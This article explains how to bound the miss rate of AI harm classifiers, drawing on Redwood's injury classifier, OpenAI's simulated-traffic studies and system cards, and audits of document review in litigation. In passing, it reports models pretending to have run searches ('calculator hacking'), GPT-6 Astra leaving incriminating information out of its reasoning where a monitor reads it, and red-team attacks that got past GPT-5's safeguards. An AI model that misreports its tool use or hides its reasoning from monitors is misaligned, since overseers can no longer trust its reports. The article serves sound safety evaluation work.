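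Agarwal and colleagues at Meta propose a check that needs no sample. They count a miss whenever a user report leads a platform to remove something it had wrongly left up. If a platform correctly removed T items and confirmed C such reports, its recall is at most T/(T + C). In their hypothetical example, a platform with a million removals and 140,000 confirmed reports has a recall of at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. If users report only a few of the misses, the upper bound is higher but still valid, as long as T includes violations removed by every route, not just by one classifier.

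The ceiling complements the lower bound on recall that a clean audit provides. It can show that a classifier is bad but not that it is good, and it depends on users objecting to what they see. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. A user who asks a chatbot for weapons instructions and gets them is an example.

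## Measuring what AI harm classifiers miss

A chatbot user who wanted weapons instructions won't report getting them, so an AI developer has to look for its classifier's misses itself. It can sample outputs from real or realistic traffic and label them. It can also collect outputs it knows to be harmful, run the classifier on them and count how many pass. Thirty known examples can give about the same bound on the miss rate as 27,000 outputs the classifier passed, but that bound applies only to harm that resembles the examples.

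### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022 Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested their injury classifier. Their model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which the classifier rejected if it gave the sentence an injury score above about 0.2%. For the test, they drew 100,033 excerpts at random, had the model continue them, and hired contractors to label every continuation, including those the classifier would have rejected. Two contractors labelled each one, and a third settled the 391 disagreements.

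The contractors found 2,447 injuries. Three of the four versions of the classifier missed two of them, and the fourth missed three. Two misses put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 0.26%. A bound this low was practical to reach because 2.4% of the continuations contained an injury.

The researchers also estimated how often an injury would get through in use. When the classifier rejected a sentence, the system generated another from the same excerpt, up to 100 times. An excerpt whose continuations were mostly rejected would therefore still produce an output in use, but it was unlikely to contribute a passed sentence to the test set. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how often each excerpt's continuations passed and weighted the excerpt by the inverse of that rate, so an excerpt with a pass rate of one in ten counted ten times. The estimated failure rate was 3.0 in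 100,000 for the original classifier, 4.9 and 3.4 for the next two versions, and 2.2 for the final one.

Each estimate rests on two or three misses. The researchers calculated error bars with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the result. For the original classifier, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 7.0 in 100,000. They thought this interval was probably too narrow. Resampling can only repeat misses already in the data. A few excerpts carried up to 100 times the weight of others, so one unseen miss on a heavily weighted excerpt could have raised the failure rate substantially. Even without the weights, two misses among roughly 72,700 passed sentences give an exact two-sided interval that extends to 9.9 in 100,000.

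The count also depends on what qualifies as an injury. Together, the four classifiers missed four different sentences, only one of which the researchers called clearly injurious. The final classifier missed a remark that a character "didn't look so good" and a sentence implying that somebody had died in the past. If the contractors had labelled both as harmless, the audit of that classifier would have found no misses, giving an upper bound of about 4 in 100,000. The contractors had to choose yes or no because a miscommunication had removed the "Unsure" option.

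Redwood checked its contractors against ten snippets with known answers and audited some of their work, but these checks don't measure how many injuries they overlooked in the test set. If every disagreement was a real injury that one contractor missed, and they missed injuries independently, both would have missed about 19 more. The classifier may well miss injuries too subtle for two readers to notice, and just two such misses would double its total.

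A random sample of 100,000 was also too small to show a difference between the original and final classifiers. Both missed two injuries in the sample, even though training on deliberately difficult examples had doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure with a special editing tool, from 13 to 26 minutes.

### Simulated traffic at OpenAI

OpenAI has since used language models to label much larger samples. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final answer to every conversation. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the answers for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

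They calculate that a misbehaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 answers. This is the rule of three in reverse, since 3/100,000 is 0.003%. They also write that the sample lets them estimate rates down to 0.001%, or one case, but one case gives a very weak estimate, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

The simulated conversations went through the same safeguards as real ones, so these rates describe harm that gets past the whole system and are close to elusion. Calculating a miss rate would also require counting the harm that the safeguards stopped.

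OpenAI could compare the WildChat estimates with the rates in production, meaning its models' real conversations with users. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rates. WildChat contains little agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and estimates for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such work had errors about 37 times as large as the rest.

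Recent private conversations gave better estimates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new models answer conversations from earlier deployments and compared the results with production after release. The average error was a factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat. Their production figures for GPT-5.4 also show how rare some harms are in ordinary use:

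| Kind of content | Cases per 100,000 answers | One case in | Chance that 30,000 answers contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 27,000 | 33% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 22,000 | 25% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 8,100 | 2% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 2,600 | under 0.1% |
| Other sexual content | 110.2 | 900 | under 0.1% |

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the production rate was 35.2. At these rates, 30,000 simulated answers would contain no cases about 60% of the time, while 30,000 real answers would contain about 11. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Real traffic is clearly the better choice for an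 audit after release.

Even the production sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and temporary chats, which someone planning serious harm may well prefer.

### The labeller's own misses

GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated and the real conversations, so agreement between their harm rates is no evidence that it detects every harm. If it missed one kind of harm every time, both rates for that harm would be zero and the prediction would look perfect. Sheahan and Carroll report no miss rate for GPT-5 Thinking, and Williams and colleagues describe their graders only as validated but possibly imperfect.

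In a separate search for new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 production samples for GPT-5.4 and found none. They assumed that their automated search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. On these assumptions, they could rule out with 95% confidence any new kind occurring in more than 0.00286% of samples. A kind that occurred at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 samples, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

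If one occurrence had been enough for detection, and the search had covered only one kind of harm, the limit would have been 3/700,000, about a seventh as high. Requiring ten occurrences allows for a labeller that misses most cases. If it had a 26% chance of detecting each case independently, it would detect at least one of ten 95% of the time. But more occurrences don't help if the labeller can't detect that kind of harm at all. The only evidence that it can is one fairly common example, calculator hacking, which the search would have found in an earlier model before release.

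A comparison between two models can also mislead if the labeller misses a larger share of one model's misbehaviour than of the other's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model. This means half as much misbehaviour only if the labeller missed the same share from both. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so the labeller may have missed more of its misbehaviour, and the true improvement could be smaller.

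For the rarest harms, even samples of this size are too small. Williams and colleagues calculate that if a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the bias.

### Why known harmful examples look cheap

Nearly all passed outputs are harmless, so auditors learn little about recall from reading them. If every example is harmful, each one tests the classifier directly. A classifier that catches all n examples has a miss rate of at most about 3/n, regardless of the base rate or the caught-harm rate. The table compares this test with an audit of passed outputs at two caught-harm rates.

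| Upper bound on miss rate | Known harmful examples, all caught | Clean passed outputs, if caught harm is 1 in 1,000 | Clean passed outputs, if caught harm is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 20% | 14 | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10% | 29 | 27,000 | 2.7 million |
| 5% | 59 | 57,000 | 5.7 million |
| 1% | 299 | 296,000 | 29.7 million |

If the classifier catches weapons instructions once per 100,000 outputs, testing it on 29 known examples replaces reviewing 2.7 million randomly sampled outputs. Many developers can't review that many, so known examples will be their only practical option for the most serious harms.

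Collecting the examples can take a long time, though. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to try to get dangerous information from the model. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible ways past its safeguards, only three of which gave specific information of practical use for making a bioweapon. At that pace, collecting 30 such examples would take about 3,800 hours, compared with 2,250 hours for 27,000 reviews at five minutes each. Experts could write harmful examples much faster, or get them from a model without safety training, but those examples might differ from the harmful outputs that real users get.

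*Automated Transcript Analysis* ran into the same difficulty with a less dangerous subject, flaws in benchmark tests. The study tested whether language models could act as scanners, detecting these flaws by reading records of AI agents taking the tests. The target was about 100 confirmed flaws of each kind, enough to measure a sensitivity near 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. An exact 95% interval for 85 detections out of 100 flaws runs from 76% to 91%.

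In its main test, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* found fewer than 100 cases of each of the four kinds of flaw, even though the reviewers deliberately read many transcripts that the scanners had flagged. The 742 reviews found 62 cases in which an agent could see the answers, 20 ambiguous answer formats, 19 tasks open to guessing and 10 tool failures. Because there were only 10 tool failures, the interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity to them ran from 42% to 100%.

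### When the result carries over to real harm

A test on known harmful examples gives the right miss rate if the classifier misses the same share of them as of the harmful outputs in real traffic. Choosing the examples at random from all harmful outputs would guarantee this on average. Redwood in effect did this by labelling every output in its random sample, but that requires far too many labels when harm is rare.

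The mix of examples affects the measured miss rate even when the test includes every kind of harm. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of one kind and 40% of another. If nine tenths of the test examples are of the easier kind, the measured miss rate is 5.8%. If real harm is evenly split between the two, the true rate is 21%. An operator who knows the real proportions can correct the estimate by weighting each kind's miss rate by its share of real harm.

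No weighting can correct for kinds of harm that the examples leave out. If these make up a share q of real harm, and the test bounds the miss rate on all other harm at u, then the bound on the overall miss rate is

(1 − q)u + q

because the classifier might miss everything in the untested share. With 30 examples and no misses, u is 9.5%. If q is 10%, the overall bound is 18.6%. Raising the number of examples to 3,000 lowers u to 0.1%, but the overall bound only falls to 10.1%. The known examples can't reveal q. A random sample of traffic limits it loosely, since a clean audit of 3,000 passed outputs in the running example shows that the classifier misses at most half of all harm, of whatever kind.

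### Examples that flatter the classifier

The easiest harmful examples to collect are the ones the classifier has already caught. The operator in the running example has 10,000 of them, all verified by experts. Testing the classifier on these would produce no misses and an upper bound of 0.03% on its miss rate, even if it missed half of all harm. A retrained version might miss a few, but the examples would still include none of the kinds of harm that the original classifier always missed.

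*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* shows how much uneven sampling can inflate apparent sensitivity. Reviewers confirmed 20 ambiguous answer formats, 14 of which GPT-5.4 had flagged, for an apparent sensitivity of 70%. But they had read a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others, so each flaw they found in an unflagged transcript stood for many more in transcripts they had not read. Weighting for this lowered the estimated sensitivity to 25%.

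The reviewers in that test could also see the scanners' output, which might have led them to agree with it. Reviewers of an earlier set of transcripts couldn't. GPT-5.4's sensitivity in detecting when agents saw the answers rose from 53% in the earlier set to 70% in the later one, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 47% to 42%. The two sets also came largely from different benchmarks, so these figures don't establish whether the reviewers were influenced.

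Testing a classifier on examples that resemble its training data also makes its miss rate look too low. To collect enough injuries for training, Ziegler and colleagues searched for telltale words, such as "sliced" near "sword" but without food words like "bread". If they had built their test set the same way, it would have consisted largely of the kind of violence the classifier had learned from. The classifiers missed four sentences in the random sample, and none of them mentions a weapon or a wound. In one, a character only sighs and says "Not like Alex", which implies that Alex has died.

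Staged examples can be too obvious. When *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* gave agents the answers to their tasks, many still did the work honestly, so there was little for a scanner to find. The scanners flagged almost all the cases in which agents were instructed to reveal that they had the answers, but the authors considered those cases much less realistic.

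Tests can also differ from real use in ways unrelated to harm. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of standard test transcripts as tests, largely from cues such as exam-style questions, but also 5.4% of real conversations. A classifier could learn to rely on similar cues and do worse without them.

Other ways of selecting examples make a classifier look worse than it is. Redwood's editing tool accepted a rewritten description of an injury only if the target classifier judged it safe, so that classifier's miss rate on the resulting examples had to be 100%. OpenAI tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that led earlier models to misbehave, and warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

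Such tests may not even show whether a system is getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the production rate of a type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 cases, and simulated traffic did so in 12. For extremism, none of the four models gave an unsafe answer to any of the Challenging Prompts, but their successive production rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers. These tests measured the models' behaviour rather than a classifier's recall, but classifier tests built from selected examples have the same problem.

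### Recall figures in system cards

AI developers publish some recall figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The GPT-5 card describes two classifiers that work in sequence. A fast one decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and if so, a slower reasoning model checks the answer for dangerous content. The table lists OpenAI's figures for both classifiers alongside Redwood's.

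| Classifier | Result | Source of harmful examples | Number of examples | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's final injury classifier | missed 2 | random sample, all labelled | 2,447 | 0.26% |
| GPT-5 topic classifier | 96.0% recall | not stated (biology conversations, not only harmful ones) | not stated | can't be calculated |
| GPT-5 reasoning monitor | 83.8% recall | deliberately hard examples | not stated | can't be calculated |
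| GPT-5 monitor, outside attacks | missed none | successful attacks on the model | 58 | 5%, if independent |

The hard examples for the reasoning monitor included borderline cases and successful attacks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor's 83.8% recall on these examples is probably lower than its recall on real traffic, unless OpenAI trained the newer version on the same attacks. Without the number of examples, readers can't tell how precise the figure is. The 95% interval would be roughly 75% to 90% with 100 examples and 81% to 86% with 1,000.

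The 83.8% also leaves out harmful answers that never reach the monitor. An answer gets there only if the topic classifier labels it as biology, which happens 96% of the time in OpenAI's test. If the two classifiers' misses are independent, together they catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%.

The last row comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, whose participants submitted 277 successful attacks on GPT-5. OpenAI sorted these into six techniques and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors, so it missed no harmful examples. If the 58 examples were independent, they would bound the miss rate at 5%. But attacks that use the same technique may succeed or fail together, and in the worst case the sample contains only six independent tests, which would bound the miss rate at 39%. The UK AI Security Institute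 did find an attack that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, including the monitor.

The technology site Nerds Chalk reported in 2025 that a similar monitor for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky requests in tests, and that testers had spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations. The percentage alone doesn't determine an upper bound on the miss rate, which also depends on how many requests were tested. One miss in 77 examples would give an upper bound of 6%, and ten in 770 would give 2.2%. Either bound would apply only to the kinds of request the testers had thought to try.

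## Clean audits of document review checked by blind experts

Operators can rarely check whether a clean audit was right, because checking would require the labelling that the audit was meant to avoid. Document review in litigation is sometimes an exception. Relevant documents are much more common than serious harms, so a sample of a few thousand documents can contain enough relevant ones to measure recall directly, and the parties to a large lawsuit can afford to have experts read the sample. In at least two projects, the same review went through two kinds of audit. One audit sampled only the discarded documents. In the other, an independent expert judged a sample of all the documents without knowing how the review had classified each one. The two audits often gave very different results.

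### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper that compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that a document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

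One lawyer ran the first review with aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity. The second review used an older Relativity product, Active Learning, and a team of 24 people. Active-learning software ranks the documents and sends the most promising to reviewers, then learns from their decisions and ranks the rest again. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), Cimplifi supplied the team, which didn't know it was part of a study.

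Such a review leaves three groups of documents: those reviewers accepted as relevant, those they rejected, and those the software never sent them. The usual check is a random sample of only the unsent documents. In this case the sample contained nothing relevant, and the software reported 100% recall.

A subject-matter expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from all 45,004, without seeing any earlier decision, and judged 73 of them relevant. The team had found only 64% of these. The table combines Cameron's figures with those in *Results Are In* by Keeling, one of the study's authors. The counts of documents found and missed are calculated from the percentages.

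| | Generative AI tool | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, of 73 | 64 (88%) | 47 (64%) |
| Relevant documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion, counting every document not accepted | 1% | 3% |
| Human working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The team found 47 of 73, so the 95% interval for its recall is about 52% to 75%. Sampling error in the 1,000 documents can't explain the gap between 64% and 100%.

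### Misses outside the sampled pile

The review had an elusion of zero in the sample of unsent documents but 3% across everything the team hadn't accepted. The working paper, as ACEDS quotes it, says that the two figures "answer different questions". They differ because a relevant document that a reviewer wrongly rejects goes into the rejected pile, so a sample of the unsent pile can't include it.

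None of Cameron, Keeling and ACEDS gives the size of the discard sample, but we can calculate the bound it could have supported at sizes lawyers commonly use. The expert's sample implies that the team accepted about 5,400 documents, of which about 2,100 were relevant, and missed about 1,170 other relevant ones. The unsent pile held at most the other 39,600 documents. A clean sample of 385 from a pile that large would rule out more than about 307 relevant documents, which seems to put recall at 87% or higher. A clean sample of 2,399 would raise that lower bound to 98%.

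Both bounds are well above the true recall, and a larger sample would only have made the error look more certain. The bound on the unsent pile may have been correct, but it was a mistake to treat it as a bound on everything the review missed.

If all 1,170 missed documents had instead been in the unsent pile, about 3% of the pile would have been relevant. A sample of 385 would then have contained no relevant documents only about once in 100,000 tries. Unless the sample was much smaller than that, most of the missed documents were probably elsewhere, or the people who read the sample failed to recognise them. The second explanation may account for some of the gap, because Cameron describes the sample as the team's own check, and reviewers who overlooked relevant documents during the review could have done so again in the sample.

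The software also treats each rejection as correct and learns to rank similar documents lower, so one reviewer's mistake can keep other relevant documents from ever being reviewed.

### The expert's changed calls

The expert may also have missed some relevant documents. After the blind reading, the researchers showed him 151 documents that he had judged irrelevant and the AI tool had marked relevant, along with the tool's reasons and citations. He changed 10 of them to relevant and another 6 to "borderline", which raised the number of relevant documents in the sample from 73 to 83. If the new judgments are right, he had recognised at most 88% of the relevant documents on his first reading. For an auditor with that sensitivity, the bound from a clean sample of n documents rises from 3/n to about 3.4/n.

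The changes also affect the comparison. The AI tool had already found all 10 documents, so its recall rises slightly, to 74 of 83, or 89%. The team's recall could be anywhere from 57% to 69%, depending on how many of the 10 it had accepted.

The expert took a second look only at documents that he had rejected and the tool had called relevant. He was given no reasons to doubt the 73 documents he had called relevant, and he didn't look again at the roughly 770 that he and the tool had both rejected, which would include any relevant documents that both tend to overlook. Cameron also points out that no second expert checked the changed calls, so the expert may have changed them because the AI was right or only because it was persuasive. He did reject the AI's view in 135 of the 151 cases, which suggests that he wasn't simply deferring to it.

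### An Irish lawsuit audited both ways

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) had found similar gaps in a lawsuit over the failure of an Irish insurance company, with about $1 billion at stake. Ten barristers, paid at commercial rates, searched 169,000 documents for material on ten broad topics. For each topic they used two active-learning tools, a leading commercial product and one developed by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, both co-authors of the paper. The commercial provider recommended a discard sample as the final check.

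For the blind audit, the researchers sorted each topic's documents into 11 piles according to which tool had retrieved them and how the barristers had coded them. Without seeing the earlier decisions, an independent reviewer then judged 400 documents from each of ten piles and 1,600 from the pile of documents that neither tool had retrieved. The lawsuit settled before they could audit four of the topics.

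The table gives the commercial tool's recall for the other six. The last column comes from a companion paper about the same project, *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues.

| Topic | Discard sample, read by original reviewers | Same sample, read by others | Blind sample of every pile | Blind sample, companion paper |
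|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

For topics 1, 3 and 9, the recall estimated from the discard sample was around 90%, while the estimate from the blind sample was between 55% and 69%. For topic 4, the discard sample gave the lower estimate, so the method doesn't always overestimate recall.

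The exact gaps are uncertain. In the companion paper, the gap for topic 3 shrinks from 20 percentage points to 1, and neither paper explains the change. The formula that O'Halloran and colleagues print for the blind estimate also adds up relevant documents from the samples without scaling each count to the size of its pile. If they calculated recall that way, they gave small piles too much weight. Both papers report the large gaps for topics 1, 7 and 9.

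O'Halloran and colleagues blame the gaps partly on the people who read discard samples. They are often the original reviewers, who know that the documents are supposed to be irrelevant and that the work is nearly over. Harbison and colleagues add that these readers have an incentive to find little, since every relevant document they find lowers the reported recall. But for topics 1, 3 and 7, other reviewers read the same sample and got the same or higher recall, so those gaps can't be explained by the original readers' bias. They could be explained by relevant documents among the ones already rejected. For topic 9, changing only the readers lowered recall from 91% to 40%.

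One discard sample in the project, for topic 6, seems to have been completely clean, as the independent readers' result was 100% recall. This topic had no blind sample, but Grossman and Cormack's tool provides a rough check. The barristers had found about 4,900 relevant documents with the commercial tool, and had already found about 5,400 with Grossman and Cormack's when the settlement cut that search short. If those codings were right, the commercial tool's recall was at most about 91%. Harbison and colleagues say topic 6 was defined so ambiguously that readers could justify calling practically every document in the sample irrelevant. A vague harm policy could produce a clean audit in the same way.

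### Who gains from these results

Both studies have commercial interests behind them. O'Halloran and colleagues wanted to convince a court that Grossman and Cormack's tool was at least as good as the commercial one, and a high recall for the commercial tool would have made that harder. They don't name the commercial tool, but ACEDS identifies it as Relativity's.

Relativity has promoted the Redgrave study heavily. It published Keeling's article on its blog and offers the study for download in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, which advertises 98% fewer review hours. The trade site eDiscovery Today repeated the blog's lessons in *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026). Relativity sells both tools that Redgrave compared, so a poor result for the older one helps it sell the newer one.

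That is a reason to be cautious about the gap between 88% and 64%, but less of a reason to doubt that discard samples can overstate recall, because researchers aligned with two competing products reached that conclusion separately. Their agreement doesn't settle how large the overstatement is. According to Cameron, Redgrave says the 64% reflects this team and set-up, not active learning in general.

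### Blind validation

A blind audit measures how closely a review agrees with an expert, and two experts often disagree. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, estimate that if one expert judged a whole collection and a second expert checked the result, recall and precision would each be about 65%. Redgrave's team had almost exactly that recall but much lower precision, at 39%. Some of its 26 misses may therefore be documents that competent lawyers would disagree about.

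For this reason, *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compares a review's recall with what people would have achieved by reading every document, rather than with perfect recall. It presents two designs that build blind judgments into the review to make this comparison. The judgments have to be independent of the process under test, but in ordinary practice the same decisions are often used to train the software, decide when to stop the search and validate the review.

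An operator could apply the same principle to a harm classifier by mixing the audit sample into the reviewers' normal queue of flagged outputs. Reviewers who know that the classifier passed an output expect it to be harmless, so hiding this from them makes them judge the output on its content.

### What courts have required

American courts have ordered both kinds of audit. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), where the parties were searching by keyword, a federal court ordered an elusion test on the documents the keywords hadn't retrieved.

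Earlier that year, an order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation had gone further. Grossman wrote it as special master, an expert the court had appointed to help manage the case. It called for samples of 500 documents that reviewers had accepted, 500 they had rejected and 2,000 they had never seen.

Douglas Forrest's article for ACEDS shows how much the extra samples can matter, with an invented review of 5 million documents:

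| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

With only the sample of unreviewed documents, lawyers would count all 250,000 accepted documents as relevant and put recall at 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Forrest chose an extreme case, in which 40% of the rejected documents are relevant, but it shows that recall can be low even when the sample of unreviewed documents is clean. If the 2,000 documents in that sample had contained nothing relevant, the estimate from that sample alone would have been 100%, and the estimate from all three would still have been 43%.

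In *Insulin Pricing* (2025), a federal court in New Jersey rejected a defendant's plan to rely on a discard sample and ordered the *Broiler Chicken* method instead. The judge said she was reluctant to impose the other side's validation method, and limited her finding to the record before her. ACEDS reports a similar order in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers. Forrest has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, so he is not a neutral observer.

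### The case for the simpler test

The main argument for sampling only the discards is proportionality. US federal rules require the burden of discovery to be proportionate to its benefit, and every document read for validation costs money but adds little to the evidence. Grossman and Cormack, who criticize the discard sample, concede part of this argument. They write that even with a precise estimate of recall, lawyers wouldn't know whether further searching would find enough to justify the effort. They also doubt that any single project can measure its recall precisely, and say that samples of 385 or 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

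A discard sample also directly tests the stage that worries people most. In *City of Rockford*, the other side feared that the keywords would miss relevant documents, and any they missed would be in the pile that the court ordered sampled.

The extra work is modest, though. The *Broiler Chicken* method adds 1,000 documents to a discard sample of 2,000, which takes 20 more hours at 50 documents an hour. That is less than 2% of the time that Redgrave's team spent on its review, and the lawyers learn about the pile where that team's missing documents probably were. Redgrave's result suggests that a discard sample alone can miss even a major failure if the failure is in the human part of the process. A discard sample alone therefore seems adequate only when software makes the final decision and no person or second system can overrule it.

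### Outputs that were flagged and then cleared

Many harm classifiers are only a first stage, after which a person or a slower model checks the flagged outputs and clears those that seem to be false alarms. An audit of only the outputs the classifier passed can't find harmful outputs that were cleared by mistake.

In the running example, experts read 20,000 flagged outputs and cleared 10,000 of them. Suppose 2,000 of the cleared outputs were actually harmful. The classifier then caught 12,000 harmful outputs, and a clean sample of 30,000 passed outputs bounds its miss rate at 7.7%. But the classifier and experts together let through at least 2,000 of 12,000 harmful outputs (17%), and possibly as many as 2,998 of 12,998 (23%). An operator who trusted the experts would report a miss rate of at most 9.1%.

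The remedy is to sample from all the outputs that the system finally treated as harmless, by whatever route, which number 9,990,000 in the example. A simple random sample of 30,030 would include about 30 cleared outputs. If a fifth of all cleared outputs were harmful, the chance that those 30 included no harmful ones would be about 1 in 800. If only 2% were harmful, the chance would be more than half.

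Sampling the cleared pile more heavily is better because harm is probably more concentrated there. Reading 300 cleared outputs in addition to 30,000 passed ones adds only 1% to the number of reviews. Even if only 2% of cleared outputs were harmful, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one. If both samples are clean, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the two routes together let through no more than 998 harmful outputs, and the 9.1% bound then applies to the whole system.

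Each further stage needs the same treatment, because the stages' recall rates multiply. In Grossman and Cormack's example, a keyword search with 70% recall, followed by software with 80% and human reviewers with 75%, finds only 42% of the relevant documents. With GPT-5's two-stage safeguards, a sample limited to conversations that the topic classifier did not flag would contain none of the reasoning monitor's misses.

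Harmful outputs that reviewers wrongly clear can also make the classifier worse. If an operator retrains it on them as examples of harmless content, it may stop flagging similar outputs. The same thing happened in active learning, where each wrong rejection taught the software to rank similar documents lower. An audit of the outputs the classifier passes could then include these, but its reviewers would have to recognise a kind of harm that earlier reviewers had cleared.

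## How reviewer errors change the bound

Reviewers sometimes judge a harmful output harmless, and the audit then comes out as if nobody had sampled that output. All the bounds so far assume that this never happens, so they are too low when it does. Reviewers also report harm that isn't there, and these false reports can outnumber the few real misses.

### Correcting for overlooked harm

Let s be the reviewers' sensitivity, the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful output as harmful. A sampled output then produces a finding only if it is harmful and the reviewer recognises it, which has probability e × s. The chance of a clean audit is (1 − es)^n, and setting this to 5% gives

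e ≈ 3/(ns)

A clean audit therefore bounds only the product of elusion and reviewer sensitivity, s. An audit can come back clean because the classifier is excellent or because the reviewers are inattentive, so the operator has to measure s separately. If reviewers recognise half the harmful outputs they read, the required sample doubles. The table applies the formula to the running example and treats the 10,000 catches as exact.

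| Reviewer sensitivity (s) | Upper bound on elusion | Bound on miss rate after 27,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a 10% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0/n | 10% | 27,000 |
| 90% | 3.3/n | 11% | 30,000 |
| 75% | 4.0/n | 13% | 36,000 |
| 50% | 6.0/n | 18% | 54,000 |
| 25% | 12/n | 31% | 108,000 |
| 10% | 30/n | 53% | 270,000 |

An operator who ignores the correction will pass bad classifiers too often. With s at 50%, a classifier exactly at the 10% limit has a 22% chance of a clean audit instead of 5%.

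Having a second person read every output raises s, but it is an inefficient use of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer recognises 75% of harm, independently of the others. Reading 27,000 outputs twice is equivalent to about 25,300 perfect reviews, while reading 54,000 outputs once is equivalent to 40,500. If the operator knows s, it is always better to have the second reviewer read new outputs.

Reviewers may also overlook harm among the flagged outputs, so the classifier may have caught more than they counted. If they overlook the same share of harmful outputs in the flagged and passed groups, the errors cancel and the 10% bound on the miss rate still holds. But people seem to be worse at recognising things that rarely appear, and in the example half of the flagged outputs are harmful, compared with perhaps one in 9,000 passed outputs.

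### Searching for rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for targets in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of cancer screening, reports that the volunteers' miss rate rose about fourfold when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

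Professionals working on real cases show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

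If reviewers recognised 88% of the harmful outputs the classifier flagged and 70% of those it passed, as these radiologists did with cancers, the 10% bound in the running example would rise to about 12%.

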